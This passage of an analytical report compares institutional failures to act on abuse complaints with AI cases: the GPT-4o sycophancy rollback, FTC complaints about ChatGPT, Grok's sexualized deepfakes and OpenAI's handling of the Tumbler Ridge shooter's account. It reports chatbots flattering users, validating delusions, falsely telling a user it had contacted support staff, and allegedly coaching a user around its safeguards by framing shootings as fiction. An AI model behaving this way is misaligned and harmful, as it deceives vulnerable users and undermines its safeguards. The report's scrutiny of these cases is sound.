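These accounts are strong evidence that failures like Rotherham's also happened elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of how often institutions mishandle complaints, because survivors may have had less reason to come forward if an adult had believed and protected them.

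The Australian commission hired Donald Palmer, a professor of management who studies wrongdoing in organizations, to explain why such different institutions had failed in similar ways. In *The Role of Organisational Culture in Child Sexual Abuse in Institutional Contexts* (2016), he and his colleagues used the commission's case studies to show how shared beliefs affect whether adults commit abuse, whether others detect it, and how they respond. Adults who believe that boys need rough treatment can mistake an assault for discipline. Those who believe that children in care tell lies can more easily reject a report, and a child who knows that adults think this may never make one.

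Palmer paid special attention to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called total institutions, such as children's homes and some boarding schools, where people live, eat and work under one authority, cut off from outsiders. Children there may have no other adult to tell, and may come to accept the institution's idea of what is normal. Rotherham fits this part of the theory badly because its victims moved freely around the town and many lived with their parents, who also complained. But Rotherham and the closed institutions had in common a belief that certain children's word counted for little.

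Nearly all of Palmer's case studies involved abuse, so they are more useful for explaining how complaints fail than for predicting which schools or churches will fail.

### Records and outside oversight

Because people often take years to report abuse, it matters how long institutions keep their records. The Australian commission recommended that institutions keep records of alleged sexual abuse for at least 45 years, and IICSA recommended 75. Under Interlochen's seven-year rule for personnel files, a record made when a child was ten could be gone before she finished high school.

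Records help less if only one employer can see them. New South Wales has addressed this since 1999 with a *reportable conduct scheme*. When someone accuses an employee of mistreating a child, the head of the organization must notify an outside regulator, investigate, and send the regulator the findings. The regulator can monitor the investigation or conduct its own. It can also see when the same person is accused at several workplaces, even if no accusation leads to a conviction. In December 2017 the commission's final report recommended such a scheme for the whole country. Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory had started theirs that July, and Western Australia and Tasmania have since followed.

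IICSA proposed a Child Protection Authority with the power to inspect any institution that works with children, and Bevan Brittan reports that the government has consulted on creating one. New Zealand's inquiry also called for an independent regulator for care. But Ofsted's record in Rotherham shows that an outside inspector can miss what an institution's own youth workers are saying. The Australian schemes avoid some of that risk because the regulator receives individual allegations as they arise.

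### Laws that require people to report

All three inquiries recommended mandatory reporting, a legal duty on certain people to tell the authorities when they know of or suspect child abuse. Every Australian state already had such a law, but the laws covered different professions, and the commission wanted all of them to cover clergy and several other groups. IICSA proposed a duty for police officers and for people who work with children or hold positions of trust over them. They would have to report if they saw abuse, if a child or an abuser told them about it, or if they noticed recognized signs of it. Failing to report would be a crime in the first two situations.

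Some of the best evidence comes from Western Australia, which in 2009 began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a New Mandatory Reporting Law*, compared the three years before the law with the four years after it:

| Annual average | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from these professions | 662 | 2,448 |
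| Reports investigated | 451 | 1,363 |
| Reports substantiated | 160 | 327 |

Investigators received nearly four times as many reports and confirmed twice as many cases, so the share of reports confirmed fell from 24% to 13%. The extra reports were weaker evidence on average, but they led to many children whom the authorities would probably have missed. The legal duty may not explain the whole increase in confirmed cases, because the law came with training and there was no second state for comparison. The share of reports that the authorities investigated also fell at first, then recovered as they adapted.

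The most common objection to mandatory reporting is overload. In a 2016 Home Office consultation, only 12% of respondents, many of whom worked in child protection, favored mandatory reporting, and 63% wanted to give existing reforms more time. They worried that staff would report trivial matters to protect themselves. Others argue that a teenager who wants to talk in confidence will say nothing if she knows that talking will start an investigation. Catholic leaders in Australia have objected to laws that cover confession, and Peter Comensoli, the Archbishop of Melbourne, said he would rather go to jail than break its secrecy.

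The concern about confidentiality deserves more attention than it usually gets, since some of Smyth's victims did not want the police involved. But a duty to report need not force a victim to testify, and it would have made it much harder for the men who read Ruston's report to agree to keep quiet. The duty would have achieved less in Rotherham, where youth workers reported constantly without one and the police and social services already had the names. More reports do little good if the people receiving them still think a 12-year-old can consent.

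Victoria made it a crime in 2014 for most adults to withhold information about sexual offenses against children, and in 2020 it extended mandatory reporting to clergy, including what they hear in confession. Ireland has required many professionals to report since December 2017, under a law with no criminal penalty of its own. In February 2025, the UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a duty to report in England. The duty was weaker than the one IICSA had proposed. It did not cover recognized signs of abuse, and people who failed to report could be barred from working with children but not prosecuted. Stopping someone else from reporting would be a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

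## ChatGPT and Grok: what happened to reports from users

Unlike the youth workers in Rotherham, who knew many of the girls they wrote about, an AI company knows almost none of its users, and much of their feedback is a single click. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could rate its answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. That April, such ratings helped produce an update that flattered people, and then contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

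### A flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Friday, April 25. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. (Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or their own good.) The company had run automated tests, tried the model with a small number of users, and asked experienced staff to talk to it. The test scores generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like it. But some of the staff said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold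 back the update because of these impressions alone. It released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers had not named sycophancy, but some were worried about a change in the model's tone and style. Under the rules of the time, that concern could not stop a launch. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. The warning was therefore partly normalized, as a matter of style, and partly siloed, because the research that might have explained it was not part of the release process.

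The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and trial results over the testers (Willison, 2025). In OpenAI's defense, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a company that canceled every update someone found odd would release very few. But it could have delayed this one for a few days and asked the testers what felt wrong. Since staff were already worried about sycophancy, somebody would probably have thought to test for it.

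### Why thumbs-up ratings outweighed the testers

Suppose 10,000 people try a new version of a chatbot and rate one answer each, and the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 70% to 73%. With so many ratings, that rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose also that the new version seriously harms one user in a thousand, perhaps by encouraging a delusion. Even if all ten of those people switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the share of thumbs-up ratings would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Some would not switch, because a person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may be delighted with the answer.

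The ratings measure precisely whether people liked an answer, but they measure harm poorly, and good ratings can even be evidence of sycophancy. To take an invented example, suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates but only 20% of others. By Bayes' rule, their unease raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that trial users, who enjoy flattery, prefer the new version for 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of others. A favorable trial then raises the chance to 31%. Whenever flattery improves ratings, good ratings are a reason to worry slightly more about flattery, but OpenAI took them as a reason to worry less.

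The company had also used the ratings in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval thus helped cause the problem and later made it seem that there wasn't one. Michigan State made a similar mistake when it asked Larry Nassar's colleagues, who were not independent of him, to judge his technique.

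OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when trial results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It admitted that it had not treated deeply personal advice as a primary focus, although many people had begun using ChatGPT for it.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

OpenAI could see the April problem within days because it affected many conversations at once. Individual users whose conversations had gone badly wrong were much harder to notice. Some of them, or their relatives, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

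Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, published in 2025, draws on 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received over about a year and that Gizmodo obtained through a freedom of information request. Some people could not cancel a subscription or had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites, and one said the chatbot's feeding advice had made a puppy sick. Gizmodo did not say how many of the 93 complaints alleged psychological harm. Seven of the eight it printed alleged psychological or emotional harm to the user or a relative, but its reporters had focused on that theme, so the share among all 93 may have been much lower.

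A mother in Utah said ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. A user in Virginia, aged 60 to 64, described going more than 24 hours without sleep after ChatGPT wrote about plots to assassinate them. The user wanted a human representative to contact them immediately and asked OpenAI to treat the complaint "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report".

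A chronically ill subscriber in Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT to save some writing. According to the complaint, the chatbot said it had referred the problem to human support staff and was contacting them every hour, but it had contacted nobody. A user who believes this has little reason to look for a real way to report the problem.

None of this shows how OpenAI treated people who did reach it. Those who got a helpful reply had less reason to write to the FTC.

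### What unverified complaints can show

Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed personal details from them. They also can't be used to estimate the rate of harm, because few people harmed by a chatbot would think of writing to a trade regulator. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, so there was about one complaint for every 7.5 million users.

Causation is even harder to establish. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness, and a relative's complaint might look much the same whether the chatbot made the illness worse or merely echoed it. Some complainants also relied on the chatbot's own statements, including one who reported that ChatGPT had admitted it was programmed to deceive people. Chatbots can make such confessions when users press them, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI designed the product.

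Still, people in several states described much the same thing, a chatbot that confirmed frightening or grandiose beliefs. Publicity does not easily explain the resemblance, because six of the eight printed complaints date from June 2025 or earlier, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August that posts about "AI psychosis" had gone viral in recent weeks. The April update was not the only cause either. The Pennsylvania user's conversations took place from April 3 to 5, and a user in Washington state described one on April 11, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update.

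This was enough to justify an inquiry, and OpenAI could have made one more easily than a school or police force could. A headmaster, for example, may have to work out what a coach said in a car. Chatbot companies usually have a transcript, so with the family's permission, an OpenAI employee could have checked whether ChatGPT had told the son in Utah to stop taking his medication, though this would not prove what caused his breakdown.

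People who review these reports need to be patient with how the reports are written. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint" and hundreds of inventions, but ended by asking for help and writing "I feel very alone". Anyone who rejected the whole message because of the soulprint claim would miss that the user was in distress.

### Grok and people who never used it

Most of the complaints Gizmodo printed came from ChatGPT users. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could also harm people who had never used it. Grok is built into the social network X, which has the same parent company. In late December 2025, xAI made it easier for users to edit other people's pictures there, and within days people were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images.

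Ratings would have been useless here, because a user who asked for such an image and got it would have been satisfied. The person pictured might not have an X account and might never learn that the image existed. If someone made it in the separate Grok app, nobody else could see it without a link.

Two regulators have published useful accounts of what followed. One is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which takes its title from Canada's privacy law for businesses. The other is a statement from the British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026). Together they give these dates:

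| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 23–24, 2025 | xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X |
| December 28 | X and xAI began investigating; Grok's account apologized for an image of two young girls |
| January 5, 2026 | Ofcom contacted X |
| January 8 | xAI introduced a block on sexualized images of real people for Grok's public account on X, and limited that account's image tools to paying users |
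| January 12 | Ofcom opened an investigation |
| January 14 | xAI extended the block to the Grok app and to private chats on X |
| January 15 | Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation |
| January 26 | The European Commission opened an investigation |

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it started its crisis protocol shortly after learning of concerns people had raised in public. This suggests that publicity, rather than X's reporting forms, prompted the response. The first technical block came 11 days later. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. If that is right, each day of delay allowed about 270,000 more. The commissioner did not endorse any particular number. X had written in its revised privacy assessment that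 the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol, but the commissioner found the response insufficient and too slow.

The commissioner also asked the companies how many harmful images of real people Grok had made. X replied that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in the Grok app. The number of removed posts does not show how many reports X rejected, or how long the people in the pictures waited for the posts to be removed.

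Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on January 15 over sexual images of her made with Grok. She says she asked both publicly and privately for the images to be taken down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In an Associated Press story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, she says X first replied that the images did not break its rules. One of them, according to her lawsuit, was a photo of her at 14, altered to show her in a bikini. She says X then promised to stop such use of her image but let it continue. She says it also removed her paid subscription and verification mark and stopped her from earning money on the site.

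When the Associated Press asked about these allegations, xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". It also sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its user agreement required her to bring her case there. If her account is accurate, X dismissed her report and then retaliated against her for it. She had a million followers and a lawyer, which most people in these pictures would not have had.

### Why the companies were unprepared

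Before the scandal, xAI considered the risk that people would use its models to make sexual images for blackmail. It rated the occasional sexualized deepfake a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. It also decided that Grok's public account on X needed no separate assessment, since it only offered another way to use existing features. The Canadian commissioner disagreed, because images made through the public account are visible to everyone reading the conversation.

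Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found a similar gap in the three annual risk reports that X had filed under European law. None mentioned Grok as a risk, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post article reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could not have handled many reports, even with a good reporting form.

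X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent words such as "floss". They said they were taking all reasonable steps. In March, X told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but did not give the original number. The commissioner recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could prove its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits.

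The problem continued in some form. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Reuters found that Grok would make sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

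Ofcom's investigation was still open at its most recent update, on October 14. It now focuses on whether X protects people from illegal content and handles reports and complaints properly, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). British law requires X to make reporting easy and to act appropriately on complaints. But the rules on illegal content generally do not cover a picture that someone makes privately in the Grok app and does not share with other users there. The help a victim can get from Ofcom may therefore depend on which version of Grok the abuser used.

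### Where people can report in 2026

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, including four that belong to major developers. Anthropic and OpenAI run their programs for security researchers through HackerOne and Bugcrowd respectively, which collect researchers' reports for clients. Google runs its own program. OpenAI also has a form for reporting harmful content.

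| Route | What it covers | Anonymous reports | Provides for sharing with other organizations | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability program | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No | No |

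A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, such as a prompt that gets around a safeguard. The mother in Utah was reporting harm she believed was already happening, which is closest to what OpenAI's content form covers. That form is the only one of the four that doesn't provide for sharing or public disclosure. The other eight systems belong to security agencies, incident databases and similar bodies, and most accept reports about any company's AI.

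Even among the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to, many did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting systems, or which one applied to a particular problem. Google's program accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Such guidance matters for reports about Grok because a person who saves an illegal image as evidence may be committing a crime.

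Developers can also learn of problems without anyone filing a report. Software can flag dangerous conversations, as it did at OpenAI months before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well these routes work. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. X now gives Ofcom quarterly figures on reports of suspected terrorist and hate content. In May 2026, after civil society groups complained that X did not follow up on flagged posts, the company promised to review such content within 24 hours on average (Boston 25 News' *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down*). The promise did not cover Grok's sexualized images. By October X had met its speed targets, although Ofcom was still concerned about how well it removed terrorist and hate content. A company can meet a speed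 target by rejecting reports quickly, so regulators also need to check samples of its decisions.

### A shared form for reporting flaws

A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards will often defeat another's. But a researcher who finds such a prompt may tell only one developer, or nobody, for fear of being sued for breaking the terms of service. In 2025, Longpre and 33 coauthors proposed a remedy based on how the software industry handles security holes. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes their proposal.

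Their proposal starts with a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and estimates how often the bad output appears. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed published rules, and would pay rewards for finding safety problems as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected developer, app maker and agency, then to the public after a delay for repairs.

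FLARE-AI already does part of this. It can send one report to many organizations at once, using a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The 2025 proposal on AI flaw disclosure acknowledges several risks. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and small developers may struggle to connect their systems to it. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A developer might call a chatbot's warmth a feature while a user's family calls it dangerous. Cohen and Sherrets support the proposal in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, but they work for a company that would profit from more reporting programs.

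The standard report also suits some harms better than others. A tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off could have used the report to show how often the model praised a terrible plan. The mother in Utah could not have reproduced weeks of her son's conversations or said how often other users got the same advice. She would have needed a short form, a person to read it, and someone at the company with permission to view the transcript.

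FLARE-AI reduces the danger from attackers by not storing reports centrally, but this means it cannot detect when five strangers describe the same harm. An incident database that receives all five reports could, but only if the senders choose to include it. Sending one report to several places can also inflate the count. If a user's complaint reaches a developer and two databases, an analyst who combines their records might count it as three complaints. A reference number that stayed with each report would let the analyst distinguish copies of one user's report from reports by three different people.

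## Tumbler Ridge: an account flagged at OpenAI eight months before a shooting

The mother in Utah could find nobody at OpenAI to tell about her son, but the company's staff learned of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT without any complaint, because its software flagged them. In June 2025 employees discussed calling the Canadian police about her, but OpenAI only banned her account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

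### What OpenAI confirmed and what others allege

Two weeks after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then decided the user had broken OpenAI's rules. But the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police. When the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

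OpenAI has also confirmed that it flagged the first account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

The staff's response is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

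British Columbia's government goes further, alleging in a lawsuit that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Other plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

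These versions suggest different reasons for the company's decision. If some of a dozen employees wanted to call the police and others did not, managers had to settle a disagreement and may have applied the company's rule in good faith. If executives responsible for OpenAI's public image overruled its reviewers, they may have dismissed the report because accepting it would have hurt the company. No court has yet decided which version is right.

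The public has also not seen the conversations. Mother Jones, an American magazine, published two articles about them in the fall, and The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes both. According to one, ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. According to the other, it told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. The magazine did not name its sources. Even if the articles are accurate, their relevance to the June 2025 decision depends on which of these messages the reviewers could see at the time.

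Outsiders may soon be able to check the chat logs. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that they be released on December 8, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued to keep the logs sealed, partly on privacy grounds.

### A credible and imminent risk

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only when it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

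A case in Florida clearly meets that test because the user identified a victim and gave a deadline. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police arrested him in May 2026, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story. By contrast, a user who describes one shooting after another, without saying whom she would shoot or when, may seem credible but gives a reviewer no reason to call the danger imminent.

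A rule like this makes poor use of repetition. Each new violent message is some evidence that the user is serious, though weaker evidence than a complaint from a stranger, because messages from one person aren't independent, as the Bayes calculation assumed reports were. But more messages don't bring an attack closer in time. After several days of them, a reviewer could be much more worried and still have to conclude that the case didn't meet the rule. If she judged each message separately, she might not become more worried at all.

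OpenAI may have applied the rule correctly as written, because the attack came about eight months after the ban and few people would call that imminent. If so, the rule was at fault, and training reviewers to follow it more carefully would not have helped.

The rule was about risk, but O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified *planning*. A person can be dangerous without telling a chatbot their plans. OpenAI has since accepted this, and its revised criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

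The warning signs were also spread across different places. OpenAI had the chats. On the gaming platform Roblox, Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall. The police had dealt with her over her mental health. OpenAI's reviewers would probably have learned more from either of the last two facts than from another day of chats, but they had no access to police records. Officers who received the chats could have compared them with what they already knew.

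The reviewers also had few choices between banning the account and calling the police. A school that is worried about a coach can open a confidential inquiry before it has enough evidence to fire him. OpenAI could not interview Van Rootselaar's teachers or her doctor, so its only way to start a real inquiry was to tell someone in Canada. It reserved that step for imminent danger, which is a suitable threshold for an emergency response but too high for starting an inquiry.

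### What a ban leaves in place

A ban stops a user from getting more help through one account and shows her that the company has noticed, but it does not make her less dangerous. If she moves to another company's chatbot, OpenAI will learn nothing more about her. If she opens a new account that OpenAI fails to connect with the old one, its reviewers will see her next messages without the history that made the earlier ones alarming.

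Van Rootselaar returned after OpenAI banned her. OpenAI should treat a banned user who comes back as a greater concern than a new user who writes the same things, because the ban did not deter the returning user. It could not treat Van Rootselaar this way because it did not know who she was. The men who told John Smyth to stop working with boys made a similar mistake when they relied on excluding him from their own circle.

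Leaving the account open would not clearly have been better, because OpenAI would have had to keep serving someone it considered dangerous while secretly watching her. It could have both banned her and called the police, who can continue an inquiry after an account closes. But when a company bans a user and tells nobody, it can no longer monitor her, and no one else has been alerted to do so.

OpenAI has promised to get better at recognizing returning users. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) states that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that the company tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. These measures make a ban harder to evade on ChatGPT, but they can't prevent banned users from switching to a competitor.

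### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI had good reasons to be reluctant to call the police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many write violent stories, plan violent games or vent about people they hate. If one in a thousand of those users went on to attack someone, and OpenAI referred them all, the police would have to look into 999 harmless people for every attacker.

Some of those people would be teenagers in distress, whom a visit from armed officers could frighten or even endanger. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot, including people it could have persuaded to get help. Critics of mandatory reporting similarly worry that it stops children from confiding in teachers. Soon after the shooting, the law professor Michael Geist called for AI companies to be more open about their practices rather than report more users to the police (Geist (2026), in *More Transparency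 Not Police Reporting*).

A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

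The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida case likewise received only the user's messages. Threats are harder to judge without the replies, because an officer can't tell whether the chatbot had suggested the violence or the user was continuing a story they had begun together. If OpenAI leaves out the replies for privacy reasons, doing so doesn't help the accused user.

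OpenAI can also point out that Van Rootselaar was already known to the authorities. It has asked the California court to dismiss the lawsuits so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. Its motions argue that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). This argument is about where to hold a trial, but it also has a moral version. If people who had met her did not foresee the attack, it seems harsh to expect reviewers in another country to have foreseen it from her messages alone.

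The reviewers' decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. They were probably reading other alarming conversations that month, and most of those users presumably hurt nobody.

### One telephone call

British Columbia's lawyers wrote in the lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

The best answer to the argument about numbers is that OpenAI did not have to refer everyone who writes about violence. Its software and reviewers had already picked out this account from hundreds of millions, and some of the employees who discussed it wanted to call the police. It should be compared with other accounts that worried the staff as much. If one in fifty of those users was dangerous, referring them all would have caused 49 unnecessary inquiries for every useful one. Many people would accept that to prevent killings, at least if each inquiry began with a check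 of police records rather than a visit from officers. OpenAI could estimate the real figure by finding out what happened to the users it referred, though following those it only banned would be much harder.

That the police already knew Van Rootselaar helps the province's case as much as OpenAI's. Officers who knew only about her mental health might have acted differently after learning that she had spent several days describing gun violence. They could also have looked for evidence that OpenAI could not get. In Florida, the police checked on the former girlfriend and found that she had saved screenshots of many threatening messages. The screenshots supported what the man had told ChatGPT and made a criminal case possible. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years of probation.

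But a call might have achieved nothing. The RCMP would have had to get the report to the right officers, who would have had to take it seriously, find lawful grounds to act, and do something that would still be working eight months later. The FBI's failed handoffs in the Nassar case show how easily a detailed report can get lost before it reaches the right people. The officers might also have read the messages and decided, as OpenAI did, that she had no plan.

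It is therefore reasonable to claim that a call to the police could have prevented the shooting, but nobody can know that it would have. The chat logs may show how alarming her messages were, and the RCMP's investigation may show what officers knew about her, but neither will show what the police would have done if OpenAI had warned them.

It should be easier to establish when OpenAI changed its rules. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. Global News repeatedly asked when the changes took effect and had received no answer when it reported on her letter. If OpenAI adopted them before February 10, its rules called for a referral while there was still time to make one, but its staff would have had to recheck accounts they had closed under the old criteria.

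For this reason, any institution that lowers its threshold for acting should reread its old files. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether the RCMP should see it (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

### New criteria and 200 referrals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI had already promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact with the country's police, which could remove some of the steps where a referral can get lost.

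The rules OpenAI published in April keep the phrase "imminent and credible" but give reviewers more freedom in applying it. Reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. Serious cases get a more detailed investigation, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. Under these rules, several days of violent messages should count for more than any one of them. It is still unclear how a reviewer can tell that an attack is imminent when the user has said nothing about timing. OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" for judging the risk but did not publish them with the rules.

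On October 30 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that it did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, say which countries were involved, or report how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but its only evidence is two linked news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer.

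OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with a little over two a day for violence. The gap does not prove that OpenAI underreports violence, because software can match known abuse images against a database, while someone has to judge whether a threat is real.

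Two hundred referrals could be far too many or far too few. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how often managers overruled them, and what the police found. They would also need some idea of how many of the users OpenAI decided not to report later hurt someone. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but it has not committed to including any of these figures.

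OpenAI has also added some responses that stop short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

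The alert is the only one of these measures that brings in another person who might act, and it works only for families who have linked their accounts. A parent who receives one may not know what to do. The parent may also be in danger, as in this case, where Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and brother.

### Lawsuits and a duty to report

By September 2026, victims' families had filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and school staff and former students had then filed 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

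The province had announced its own lawsuit in July, and said on September 21 that it had filed the case in California. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence for not notifying the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give her government the chat logs. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report users like Van Rootselaar, even without a new law requiring it. They will still have to guess when a court would expect a report.

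Canada's federal government could set one in advance. After meeting OpenAI in February, ministers threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices quickly, The Logic reported. In June they introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

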